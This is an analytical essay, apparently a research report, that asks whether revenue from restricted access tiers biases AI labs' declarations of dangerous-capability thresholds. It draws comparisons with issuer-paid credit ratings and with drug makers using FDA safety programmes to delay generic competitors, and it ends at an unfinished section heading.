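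Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. The declaration went against Anthropic's apparent interest, but outsiders can't check it, because METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them.

It is uncertain whether the declaration went against that interest. The day after it, Euronews' *What we know about AI giant Anthropic's blockbuster IPO plans* (2026) reported that the company was seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out plans to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. If the declaration moved the valuation by 1%, the change would be worth $14 billion,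 about 35 times the $400 million a year that Glasswing might plausibly earn, so the income from a restricted tier hardly matters by comparison.

But that 1% could be positive or negative. Investors might fear new regulation or a forced slowdown. Mowshowitz, however, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, investors might be pleased, because Anthropic told them that the plan was working.

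Legal risk could also explain the disclosure. People who buy shares can sue the company if its prospectus left out an important fact. METR had also published its estimate of a doubling on 5 November, and Anthropic already knew the conclusions because it had reviewed the text for redactions. By 10 November, staying silent would have been risky, whatever the executives privately hoped. If that risk led them to disclose, METR and securities law deserve as much credit as the company's own procedure.

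Under the policy, the declaration mainly required Anthropic to do extra security work, record-keeping and reporting. It didn't oblige the company to stop anything. In the same month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although no threshold required it to. The pause probably cost it revenue.

### With a paid tier and without

If income from vetted-access tiers drives threshold decisions, labs should declare crossings more readily in cybersecurity, where vetted customers pay for access, than in automated research, which has no paying tier. At first sight, the decisions fit this prediction. OpenAI declared a crossing in both cybersecurity decisions in the table. Anthropic declared a crossing in only one of its five research decisions, and it based that one on a forecast. FutureSearch notes that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon also lists both of its AI-research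 thresholds as not reached.

The contrast is hard to interpret because the cybersecurity decisions all come from OpenAI and the research decisions in the table all come from Anthropic. OpenAI says it treats doubtful cases as crossings, which would produce the same contrast even if no lab earned money from a tier. The abilities also differ in how they can be measured. Testers can watch a model break into a browser, but they can see the pace of research only as a trend across several models, after the work is done. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that research abilities are becoming harder to measure even in public models.

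Biology gives a fairer comparison, because both labs faced a threshold there in 2025, before they had a tier to sell, and both declared that it had been reached. In June 2026 Anthropic found Mythos 5 below its threshold for novel biological weapons while announcing a vetted programme for biologists. Neither result is what a lab seeking income from a tier would produce, although Anthropic could run the programme whatever it decided about the threshold.

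A simple count gives the same impression. Of the ten threshold verdicts in the table, three concern an ability for which the lab had or was opening a tier. Labs declared a crossing in two of those three and in three of the other seven. If verdicts had nothing to do with tiers, a split at least this favourable to the tier theory would still arise half the time. This calculation treats the verdicts as independent, which they aren't.

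Labs could keep selling their products after each declared crossing. Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex all went on sale the day their makers declared the crossings, and Astra followed two days after its declaration. Anthropic's November forecast didn't delay any particular product. The restriction that kept Mythos Preview off the general market for months came without any declaration. Labs may be declaring crossings when doing so costs them little revenue, or they may have learned to prepare safeguards before they declare. The policies are meant to produce better preparation, so the pattern alone doesn't count against the labs.

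Anthropic's standard of proof appears to vary in the way a biased lab's would, though the policies it was applying also set different tests. In 2025, with its filters ready, it treated a biological threshold as crossed because it could not rule out a danger. In August 2026 it thought it plausible that it was over the research threshold but reported that it was not. The 2025 rules were built around ruling out dangers, while the research threshold depends on whether Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, and a central estimate just under 2 is a fair reason to report that the threshold had not been crossed. A stricter company would have written the same caution into both policies.

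Outside critics have also mostly found Anthropic too reassuring. METR reached that judgement in both its reviews of the company's automated-research sections, and Cotra went further. But all three judgements concern one company and one threshold, and METR accepted the low estimate of catastrophic risk both times. Even if the three were independent, three errors would all fall on the same side a quarter of the time by chance. On cybersecurity, Marcus accuses Anthropic of exaggerating, as the tier theory predicts, but he had no access to the company's evidence.

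The timing of Anthropic's policy changes is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard eight days before activating it, replaced its research threshold two weeks after a difficult verdict, and clarified the new threshold five days before announcing Mythos Preview. But in 2026 it released an important model every month or two, so almost any revision would have fallen close to a decision. The content of the changes is better evidence. Each revision of the new research threshold removed an easier way for a model to meet it. Elsewhere, Anthropic sometimes made its commitments stricter. It added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes in March 2025 and gave its trustees the power to request outside reviews in April 2026.

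It is too early to say whether restrictions outlast the danger that justified them. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute found in July, open models with abilities like Mythos Preview's should have appeared between August and November. By November, security teams could apply to Anthropic for access instead of waiting for an invitation, which is an improvement.

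Ten verdicts are enough to make the crudest version of the theory unlikely, that a lab makes whatever declaration brings customers to its restricted tier. They are too few to reveal a modest bias. If money changed one verdict in ten on average, there would still be a 35% chance that it changed none of these ten, and an outsider would struggle to identify one that it did change. The most informative case would be one where the evidence is ambiguous, the model is ready to launch, and declaring a threshold crossed would stop the launch for months. Neither lab has yet declared a threshold crossed when doing so would cause such a delay.

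## What happened to credit ratings when the rated firm paid?

After bond issuers began paying for their own credit ratings, the ratings of ordinary company bonds seem to have risen by a fraction of a step on the rating scale. The errors were far larger for the complex securities of the 2000s. After US law raised the penalties for generous ratings, the agencies appear to have become too severe. Researchers can detect a modest bias in credit ratings by checking thousands of them against later defaults, but ten decisions about AI capability thresholds would be too few to reveal a bias of that size.

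### A threshold with money on both sides

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings run from AAA down to D, for default, in steps called notches. Bonds rated BBB- or above are investment grade, and those rated BB+ or below are speculative, or "junk". Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, explain that many pension and money market funds can hold only investment-grade bonds, and that the capital an insurer must set aside depends on the ratings of the bonds it owns. The one-notch difference between BBB- and BB+ can therefore determine whether some of the largest buyers may own a bond.

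A bond issuer wants a rating above the investment-grade line because it will pay less interest, while the buyer needs the rating to be accurate. Moody's, S&P and Fitch dominate the ratings business. They publish their ratings free of charge and collect fees from the companies they rate, an arrangement called issuer-pays.

### S&P's switch in 1974

Rating agencies used to charge investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974, so for four years both agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while it alone charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general change in the bond market can't easily explain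 this, because it should have affected Moody's ratings too.

S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, enough to cut a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save its issuer $51,000 a year. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

A more innocent explanation is that S&P's ratings rose because it learned more about the companies. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that a contract with the issuer gives an agency better access to private information. After the agencies adopted issuer-pays, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with those of agencies that investors paid. Higher ratings also predicted higher profits.

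S&P's ratings before 1974 were not necessarily neutral, because investors have preferences too. A fund that already holds a bond, for example, doesn't want it downgraded. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings favored their investor client's position. This bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Changing who pays may therefore change the direction of the bias without removing it.

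### Consulting for the companies they rated

Default rates can help distinguish between the two readings. If an agency gives a company a higher rating because it knows more about the company, that company should default no more often than others with the same rating, whereas it should default more often if the agency is doing it a favour.

Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, ran this test in India. A 2010 rule there made rating agencies disclose which of the companies they rated also bought other services from them, such as advice on managing risk. The data covered 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015, of which 473 bought such services at some point. Many companies had ratings from several agencies, so Baghai and Becker could compare the agency that sold these services to a company with others that rated it in the same year.

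The agency with the consulting contract rated the company about 0.3 notches higher. Ratings also rose with the amount paid, although the median payment was only about $7,600 a year. The previous year's payments predicted the rating at least as well as current ones. In the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents, the type of pay made no significant difference to private valuations. The Indian result suggests that money can matter when it comes from a continuing relationship.

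The gap was largest where an extra notch was most valuable. Indian insurers that sell pensions can count only corporate bonds rated AA- or better towards their allowance, and mutual funds can go down to BBB-. Among companies that agencies rated differently and that the other agencies had placed just below one of these cutoffs, the consulting agency's rating was about a full notch higher. Baghai and Becker urge caution about this result because they picked these companies partly by their ratings, which can distort it.

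Companies that bought consulting from rating agencies later defaulted more often than others with the same rating. The difference was about one percentage point a year, compared with an average default rate of 3.8%. This counts against the idea that the agencies had learned good news about their clients, or that their advice had made the clients safer. But it doesn't prove that the agencies sold ratings, because consulting may have taught companies how to get a good result from an agency's model, and the data can't distinguish that from favouritism.

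The bias occurred even though the agencies sold consulting through separate subsidiaries, with firewalls between those staff and the rating analysts, and had to disclose the income. It might have been larger without these two common safeguards.

Baghai and Becker cite a study by Butler and Cornaggia that found no significant link between fees and ratings in a small sample of US bonds, though its margin of error was wide. A 2007 review by Mehran and Stulz concluded that large studies of conflicts of interest in finance usually find weaker and more benign effects than journalists and politicians describe. That fits the evidence on ordinary company bonds fairly well, since the best estimates of the effect there are a fraction of a notch.

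### AAA ratings before the 2008 crisis

The review came out just before the industry's worst failure, which involved collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds with money it raises by selling investors its own debt in layers, called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if many of the assets in the pool are mediocre. The bank arranging the deal wants as much of the CDO as possible rated AAA, because investors accept less interest on that part.

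An agency used a computer model to estimate how much of the pool might default, and therefore how large the AAA tranche could safely be. Its analysts could then adjust that size. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one leading agency's data on 916 CDOs and compared the agency's ratings with its model's results. In an earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009) report that 84% of the adjustments enlarged the AAA tranche. On average, the adjustments added AAA debt worth 12.1% of the CDO.

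The agency made the largest upward adjustments to the weakest CDOs. In the fifth of CDOs where its model allowed the least AAA debt, the model allowed 42.6% of the CDO to be rated AAA, but the agency approved 69.4%. In the top fifth, the agency approved 85.3% with almost no adjustment. Good reasons for an adjustment, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, did not explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The housing crash alone can't explain that, because it also hit CDOs with small adjustments.

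The agency had also relaxed its standard. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs it rated AAA met only its default-rate standard for AA. Griffin and Tang concluded that the adjustments and the lower standard together left the average AAA tranche with only enough protection for a BBB rating, eight notches lower.

A second paper, Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, offers more direct evidence about motive. It compares two teams at one agency that used the same model. The ratings team dealt with the banks and helped bring in business. The surveillance team monitored each CDO after the sale and had less to gain from pleasing anyone. For 355 CDOs, the surveillance team's first report came within 180 days of the rating.

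The surveillance team assumed that the assets were more likely to default together than the ratings analysts did, and joint defaults are how a top tranche loses money. It rated the assets' average quality at least one notch lower for 36.8% of the CDOs and at least one notch higher for only 9.9%. Its assumptions about joint defaults also predicted later downgrades better. Changes in the pools, the months between the two reports and the mortgage trouble of 2007 didn't explain the differences. Talent also seems an unlikely explanation, since the ratings analysts reputedly had higher pay and more staff.

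By the surveillance team's figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's test for AAA. The agency had not downgraded those tranches by the time of the report, and Griffin and Tang found that it seemed to ignore the warnings. Keeping some analysts away from clients had improved the estimates but had not changed the ratings.

### More agencies, higher ratings

Competition between agencies may not make ratings more accurate, because issuers, rather than buyers, choose the agency, and issuers don't necessarily want accuracy.

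Becker and Milbourn studied ratings from S&P and Moody's as Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious rival. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than others, so the researchers could check whether S&P and Moody's ratings changed most where Fitch gained most.

Those ratings rose as Fitch's market share grew. A typical increase in its share went with a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after more detailed controls for each company's finances. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years in industries where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

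Fitch may simply have grown in industries where default was hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default just as well in those industries, which makes this explanation less likely. The question is still open to dispute, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the evidence, comparing Becker and Milbourn's account with the view that agencies won't risk their reputation by inflating ratings. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that ratings from S&P and Moody's rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

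With CDOs, rivals influenced ratings more directly. If a bank and an agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and hire another agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies raised ratings above their own models' results when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

### When reputation is not enough

Rating agencies have long answered these charges by pointing to their reputation. They argue that an agency needs to be trusted to stay in business, so it should refuse to inflate a rating for one fee. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested this argument with a mathematical model in *Rating the raters* and found that it holds only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from work other than rating complex products.

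A simplified example, not taken from their model, shows why. Suppose an agency earns 100 a year, and generous ratings would raise its income from complex products by half. They would also carry a 10% chance of a scandal that costs the agency a full year's income, so the expected loss is 10. If complex products bring in 10, generous ratings gain the agency 5, which isn't worth the risk. If complex products bring in 40, the gain is 20, which exceeds the expected loss. The agency stays honest as long as complex products provide less than 20% of its income.

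That share matters because a scandal over one product damages the whole business, so an agency caught cheating also loses income from its other products. When most of its income comes from the product it is tempted to cheat on, that loss is small compared with the gain.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds that agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take ratings at face value and when failures are unlikely to expose the agencies. Both conditions are common in a boom. The second is a problem even in normal times, because a default may come years after the rating, and a single default does little to prove that the rating was inflated. Reputation is therefore likely to protect investors least when a market is new, profitable and hard to understand.

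### When the penalties ran the other way

In July 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation that made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and for the Securities and Exchange Commission to punish them. In practice, the penalties applied only to ratings that were too favorable. An agency could expect trouble if a company it had rated investment grade went bankrupt, but nobody was likely to sue it over a junk-rated company that survived.

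*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014) examines US corporate bond ratings from 2006 to 2012. Ratings should have become more accurate if the Dodd-Frank Act made agencies more careful. If it made them defensive instead, they should have lowered ratings regardless of the evidence, and investors should have paid less attention to downgrades. The table shows the changes across all industries and in those where Fitch had the smallest share.

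| Change after July 2010 | All industries | Where Fitch was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a junk rating | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a "false warning" | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Fall in bond price after a downgrade | Smaller by 0.37 percentage points | Smaller by 1.08 points |
| Fall in share price after a downgrade | Smaller by 1.21 percentage points | Smaller by 2.98 points |

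The second row is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure counts nearly every junk rating as a false warning, including the fair ones. A false warning here means a junk rating on a bond that doesn't default within a year, but only about 2.2% of junk-rated companies worldwide defaulted each year from 2010 to 2014, according to S&P figures that Baghai and Becker cite.

The price reactions are more convincing. Before the law, a downgrade cut a company's share price by 2.46% on average, and afterwards by only 1.25%. The bond market's reaction to upgrades didn't change. Investors seem to have concluded that agencies were now downgrading companies partly to protect themselves.

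The last column supports that explanation. S&P and Moody's became most severe in the industries where Fitch was weakest, which is where they had the most future income to protect. In Becker and Milbourn's earlier data, ratings in those industries were more accurate. A valuable reputation can therefore make an agency accurate when both kinds of mistake would hurt it, and too harsh when only one would. Dimitrov and colleagues also found that neither the recession nor weaker companies explained the lower ratings.

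The result may not extend to every market. Dimitrov and colleagues left out complex securities such as CDOs, where generous ratings had done the most damage. In *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022) found that the law's effect on how informative ratings were for investors depended on the complexity of the asset.

Overly harsh ratings also harm companies. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found that after the law, companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less than similar unrated companies, apparently because they feared a further downgrade regardless of their actual finances.

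### How closely do AI labs resemble rating agencies?

A lab has a stronger conflict of interest than a rating agency because it rates its own product. An agency that gives an honest low rating may lose one client's fee, while a lab that declares a threshold crossed may have to delay a product that much of its revenue depends on. The lab also chooses the tests and knows how they work, whereas the Indian companies may have needed consultants to learn how to get a good rating.

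The condition that Mathis and colleagues identified implies that reputation is a better safeguard against over-declaration than against under-declaration. Anthropic's restricted tier probably brings in so little of its revenue that the company would be foolish to risk its whole reputation for that income by inventing dangers, unless the indirect gains were much larger than the sales. But a lab that plays down a danger to protect a general launch is protecting its main source of income.

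The comparison with credit ratings is limited because a bond issuer almost never profits from a bad rating, whereas a lab can profit from a severe verdict on its own model, as OpenAI could with Astra. Rating agencies became more severe after 2010 to avoid lawsuits, but nobody paid them extra for a downgrade. A lab with a restricted tier could be severe both to avoid lawsuits and to make money.

That matters for any law that punishes labs for missing a danger but not for exaggerating one. Missing a danger does more harm, so lawmakers might reasonably accept some excess caution. But the effects of Dodd-Frank suggest that labs' declarations would also become less informative. If labs declared thresholds crossed mainly to protect themselves, governments and customers would learn to discount the announcements, including those about real dangers.

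Competition also affects labs differently. A lab can't take its model to a more lenient agency, but it can see what its rivals release. Once a competitor sells a similar model to the public, a strict verdict on its own model loses the lab more customers. Under Anthropic's policy, the rival's release could also help justify going ahead, because it lowers the marginal risk of the lab's model.

Outsiders would also find a lab's bias much harder to measure. The researchers in India could detect a difference of 0.3 notches because several agencies had rated the same companies and some of those companies later defaulted. A lab usually gives the only formal assessment of its model. If the lab restricts the model and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the restriction worked or the danger was never there. A fair comparison would need several assessors, whoever chose them, to judge the same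 models from the same evidence and publish their answers. Some reformers of credit ratings wanted a public board to assign the agencies.

The agency's surveillance analysts had access to its data, fewer reasons to please clients and more accurate assumptions, but the AAA ratings stayed in place. Better assessments of AI capabilities similarly won't help if the lab can disregard them, and the labs' embedded evaluators have no vote.

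## What happened when drug safety restrictions became valuable to the drug's maker?

Some US drug makers found that a safety restriction could keep cheaper copies of their drug off the market. The drugs' dangers were real, so the companies had no need to exaggerate them. But they fought to keep the restrictions as tight as possible, and one company insisted on a rule that it had proposed dropping less than five years earlier. A regulator decided whether each restriction was necessary, so these cases are better evidence of how companies exploit restrictions than of how money affects the person judging the danger.

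### How a safety programme can block a copy

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. If a drug's risks would otherwise outweigh its benefits, the agency can require the maker to run a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS. Some programmes only inform doctors and patients. Stricter ones control who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug, for instance by making pharmacies check a blood test first. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports that 63 drugs or drug classes had a REMS in May 2023, 59 of them with the stricter controls. It describes the evidence on whether REMS programmes work as mixed.

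A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug must first test it against the original. It usually buys samples from a wholesaler, according to PBS, but a REMS can prevent this, so the company has to ask the original's maker, its future competitor, for them. The law banned makers from using a REMS to block or delay a generic, but as Pew Charitable Trusts (2017) pointed out, it didn't explicitly require them to sell samples.

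The safety programme itself also created obstacles for generic manufacturers. They normally had to share a single safety system with the original drug's maker, so the companies had to agree on how to run it. The original maker could also patent the programme, in which case a competitor that adopted the same precautions risked a lawsuit.

Delaying generic competition can be worth a great deal to a drug's maker. The FDA estimates that a drug's price falls by nearly 40% when one generic arrives, 54% with two and more than 95% with six or more.

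### Celgene, thalidomide and Revlimid

Thalidomide caused severe deformities in thousands of babies in the late 1950s and early 1960s, after pregnant women in Europe and Canada took it for morning sickness. In 1998 the FDA let Celgene sell it as Thalomid, to treat a skin condition caused by leprosy. Celgene registered every prescriber, pharmacist and patient, and required pregnancy tests and an authorisation before each sale. In a statement to Congress, Celgene (2017) reported no birth defects from Thalomid or its two successors in over a million prescription cycles. One successor, the cancer drug Revlimid, earned the company more than $53 billion.

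In September 2020, staff of the US House Oversight Committee described how Celgene had also used these programmes against competitors. When Barr Laboratories tried to market a generic thalidomide in 2007, Celgene sued it for infringing patents on the safety programme. Barr might have avoided those patents by designing its own programme, but Celgene asked the FDA to refuse any generic thalidomide, arguing that two programmes would confuse patients. The FDA rejected the petition seven years later, after Barr had withdrawn its application.

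Another generic company, Mylan, couldn't get samples. It spent almost five years asking for Thalomid and then, from 2009 to 2012, asked for Revlimid, according to court documents described in FDAnews' *Celgene Incapable of Dismissing Lawsuit in First Written REMS Opinion*. When Mylan asked again in 2013, Celgene demanded nine categories of information about its safety precautions. In May 2014 the FDA certified Mylan's precautions and wrote that it expected Celgene to supply enough Revlimid for testing, but Celgene still refused.

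Mylan sued Celgene in 2014. In 2018, the judge agreed with Mylan that some facts were in dispute, according to the law firm Saiber (2018). Celgene settled for $62 million the following year, so no trial established whether it had broken the law.

The lawsuit uncovered an internal presentation that listed "prevention of generic encroachment" as a benefit of adopting a REMS for Thalomid like Revlimid's. A 2016 presentation on corporate goals included preventing "legislative erosion" of the programme. Neither phrase proves that the safety concern was a pretence, since a company can value a programme for both safety and profit. Celgene's refusal after the FDA had certified Mylan's precautions is better evidence of pretence, because the agency responsible for safety had by then addressed Celgene's stated concern.

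Speaking for Celgene, Alles (2020) told Congress that the company sold or offered samples to generic makers that met "critically important safety standards". Celgene had also argued that it could face lawsuits and damage to its reputation if another company's trial harmed someone, which is a fair concern with a drug that causes birth defects. But the Committee's report cites an FDA list showing that 14 generic makers had trouble obtaining enough Revlimid, and it is hard to believe that all of them were unfit to handle it.

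The REMS was only one of Revlimid's protections. The patent on its active ingredient lasted until October 2019, and Celgene had obtained or applied for at least 52 more. Mylan's economist estimated that Celgene's refusal to supply samples could cost consumers up to $637 million, but a company with samples might still have lost a patent case. The Committee also reports that Celgene raised Revlimid's price by 80% between Mylan's 2013 request and the end of 2019, but the patents alone could have allowed that increase.

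### Jazz changes its mind about Xyrem

Jazz Pharmaceuticals sells Xyrem, which treats the sleep disorder narcolepsy. The drug is a form of GHB, a sedative that attackers have used to incapacitate victims. When the FDA approved Xyrem in 2002, it accepted a plan for one central pharmacy to dispense every prescription in the country.

The FDA memorandum *Decision to waive the requirement for a single, shared system REMS* (Sharp, 2017) recounts what Jazz later told the agency about that rule. The table shows Jazz's positions alongside its commercial situation.

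| Date | Jazz's position on the single pharmacy | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | Proposes several pharmacies, to widen access "without compromising patient safety" | Jazz applies later that year to sell the drug for fibromyalgia |
| Early 2011 | Drops the proposal | A company called Roxane has applied to sell a generic, the FDA has turned down the fibromyalgia application, and Jazz has listed patents on the programme |
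| Autumn 2013 | Warns investors that changes to the programme could weaken its patents against generics | The FDA wants to end the single-pharmacy rule |
| February 2014 | Argues that the FDA's view "puts patients and others at risk" | The FDA has ordered the change |
| August 2014 | Concedes that two or more pharmacies might be able to prevent misuse | Jazz is appealing against the order |

Jazz's position matched its commercial interest each time. Fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, is far more common than narcolepsy, so in 2009 a single pharmacy would have been an obstacle to growth. By 2011 Jazz no longer expected to enter the fibromyalgia market, and it faced a generic competitor. The smaller market partly excuses the change in position, because a company with fewer patients needs fewer pharmacies. But it doesn't explain why Jazz began calling an arrangement dangerous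 after having called it safe.

Jazz Pharmaceuticals also petitioned the FDA to rescind its acceptance of any generic application, including Roxane's, submitted without a proposed risk management system.

By August 2012, the FDA had concluded that any pharmacy able to meet the same strict requirements could dispense Xyrem safely. No other FDA-required safety program (REMS) limited a drug to one pharmacy. But in February 2015 the agency approved the single-pharmacy program sought by Xyrem's maker, Jazz, because the dispute was using up staff time and the legal question behind it affected few other drugs. The FDA said its approval did not mean it agreed with Jazz.

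The generic companies still needed to share a safety system with Jazz or obtain a waiver. They wanted one vote per company, while Jazz wanted decisions by consensus until the system was running, which would have let Jazz block any decision. Each side accused the other of stalling. The FDA had no effective way to make them agree, and in January 2017 it let the generic companies run their own system. That system used several pharmacies, linked by software that checked each prescription before a pharmacy filled it. The FDA expected it to be as safe as Jazz's, partly because other REMS, including one for fast-acting fentanyl products, already used such software.

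The memorandum cites Jazz's reversal and its warning to investors as signs that the company knew its programme could delay generics, but it doesn't assign blame for the failed talks.

Jazz also kept its patents. One covered a computer system that used a single database to control prescriptions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Jazz had listed it in the Orange Book, the FDA's register of drug patents, where an improper listing can block or delay competitors. According to RAPS, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, argued in a 2022 court brief that a patent covering only a distribution system didn't belong in the register. An appeals court ruled against Jazz in 2023. Xyrem brought in $1.3 billion in 2021, four years after the waiver, according to Law360's *Fed Circ Won't Let Jazz Keep System Patent In Orange Book*.

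### What the delays cost, and what Congress did

The best-known estimates of the cost come from the generic drug industry. In *Lost Prescription Drug Savings from Use of REMS Programs*, Brill (2014) estimated the lost savings at $5.4 billion a year, about $1.8 billion of which would have gone to the federal government. The generic makers' trade association sponsored the study (RAPS 2014), and generic makers chose the 40 drugs it covered by naming those they said a REMS problem was delaying.

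Four years later, the trade association commissioned an update, Association for Accessible Medicines' *Unrealized Savings from the Misuse of REMS and Non-REMS Barriers* (2018), which raised the estimate to $13.4 billion. The announcement, Biosimilars Council's *New Study Finds Patients, Government and Insurance Lose $13.4B in Potential Savings* (2018), gave the increase as 250%, but it was 148%. Both studies also counted drugs whose makers had restricted distribution without a REMS. For a drug like Revlimid, an estimate based on the whole delay may be too high, because patents might have kept generics out even if samples had not been restricted.

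Some evidence that the problem was common comes from less partisan sources. By March 2017 the FDA had received 150 inquiries from generic companies that had trouble getting samples, according to FDAnews' *Woodcock, AAM Testify on REMS Programs Delaying Generic Competition* (2017), though these were complaints rather than proven abuses. *Don’t sell out safety*, a legal analysis of the period up to 2015, argues that critics of REMS relied on inaccurate information and that weakening the programmes would put patients at risk without good reason. The FTC supported the generic makers in two court cases over samples but brought none of its own, according to a RAPS report on a review by Congress's spending watchdog.

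Congress responded in December 2019 with the CREATES Act, which lets a generic company sue a maker that won't supply samples. It also lets the FDA approve a separate safety programme for a generic without waiting for the companies to agree on a shared one. Celgene had opposed an earlier version of the bill. The company complained that a maker would have only 31 days to agree terms before a generic company could sue, and that the FDA would have too little power to check the generic company's precautions.

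The House Oversight Committee noted in 2020 that a generic company might still need an expensive lawsuit to get samples, and that the Act did nothing about patents on safety programmes. The court fight over Jazz's patent, more than three years after the Act, supports the second point. The FDA also took down its public list of drugs whose samples generic makers had struggled to buy, so it is harder for outsiders to track the Act's effect on refusals.

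### Did the makers exaggerate the danger?

Everyone agreed that thalidomide deforms babies and that people misuse GHB, so neither company had to persuade the FDA that its drug was dangerous. The dispute was about how much restriction the danger required. Celgene argued that a second safety programme would confuse patients, and Jazz argued that a second pharmacy would put them at risk. A company can make such claims sincerely, and they are much harder to disprove than a false claim about a drug's toxicity.

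Jazz told the FDA that the agency could not approve a different programme because nobody had yet developed methods reliable enough to show that it would control the risk equally well. The FDA replied that the law required no such proof and that it could rely on its experience with similar systems. Jazz was right that the science was weak, but the same argument would protect almost any restriction, without the company that profits from it ever having to show that it is needed.

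The FDA's removal of the clozapine REMS is a useful contrast. Clozapine treats severe schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. Under the REMS, pharmacies could not dispense the drug until the prescriber had reported a blood test. Prescribers and patients campaigned against the requirement, and in November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 against it, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025). The FDA then told the manufacturers to eliminate the programme, which ended in June 2025.

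FDA (2025) reviewed 20 years of data and found that the risk of a severe reaction to clozapine was highest in the first months of treatment and never reached zero. The agency did not say that the drug had become safer, but doctors now understood the danger much better than when it went on sale in 1989. The FDA still recommends the blood tests, but it concluded that warnings on the label were enough and that the REMS could keep patients from getting the drug.

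Clozapine already had generic versions, so its REMS wasn't protecting anyone's monopoly. That may be why the main pressure came from people who found the programme a burden, and why there was no dispute like the one over Xyrem. One comparison can't prove this, because the drugs and their risks differ. A restriction can also last a long time when nobody profits much from it, as clozapine's did, because regulators need years of evidence before they feel safe removing one. If an AI lab keeps a restricted tier after similar abilities become freely available, the delay might be due to caution, profit or both.

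### Fees, deadlines and drug approvals

The FDA's decision to approve a drug is closer to a threshold decision than the disputes over samples are. The companies that apply for approval also help fund the FDA. Since 1992, drug makers have paid it fees, and in return it has promised to work quickly. By 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent reviewing new drugs. The FDA aimed to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

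Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether the deadlines led to worse decisions. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs, and counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. In their original results, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had one of these problems, compared with 3% of the others.

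The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these numbers. One of its deputy directors, Douglas Throckmorton, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records were missing many too.

KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The rate for near-deadline drugs was therefore three times as high, down from nearly five times before the correction. These percentages represent roughly 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance,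 but with so few cases, a handful of disputed warnings can change the result considerably.

The study doesn't show that the fees made the FDA favour drug companies. The agency promised only to decide by the deadline, and it could do that by refusing a drug. Difficult applications may also take longer to review and involve riskier drugs, which would produce some of the same pattern. If the deadlines did cause harm, it was probably because reviewers had to stop looking for problems too soon. An AI lab's launch date could have the same effect on its safety staff, even if none of them wanted a particular verdict.

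### Advisers with ties to drug companies

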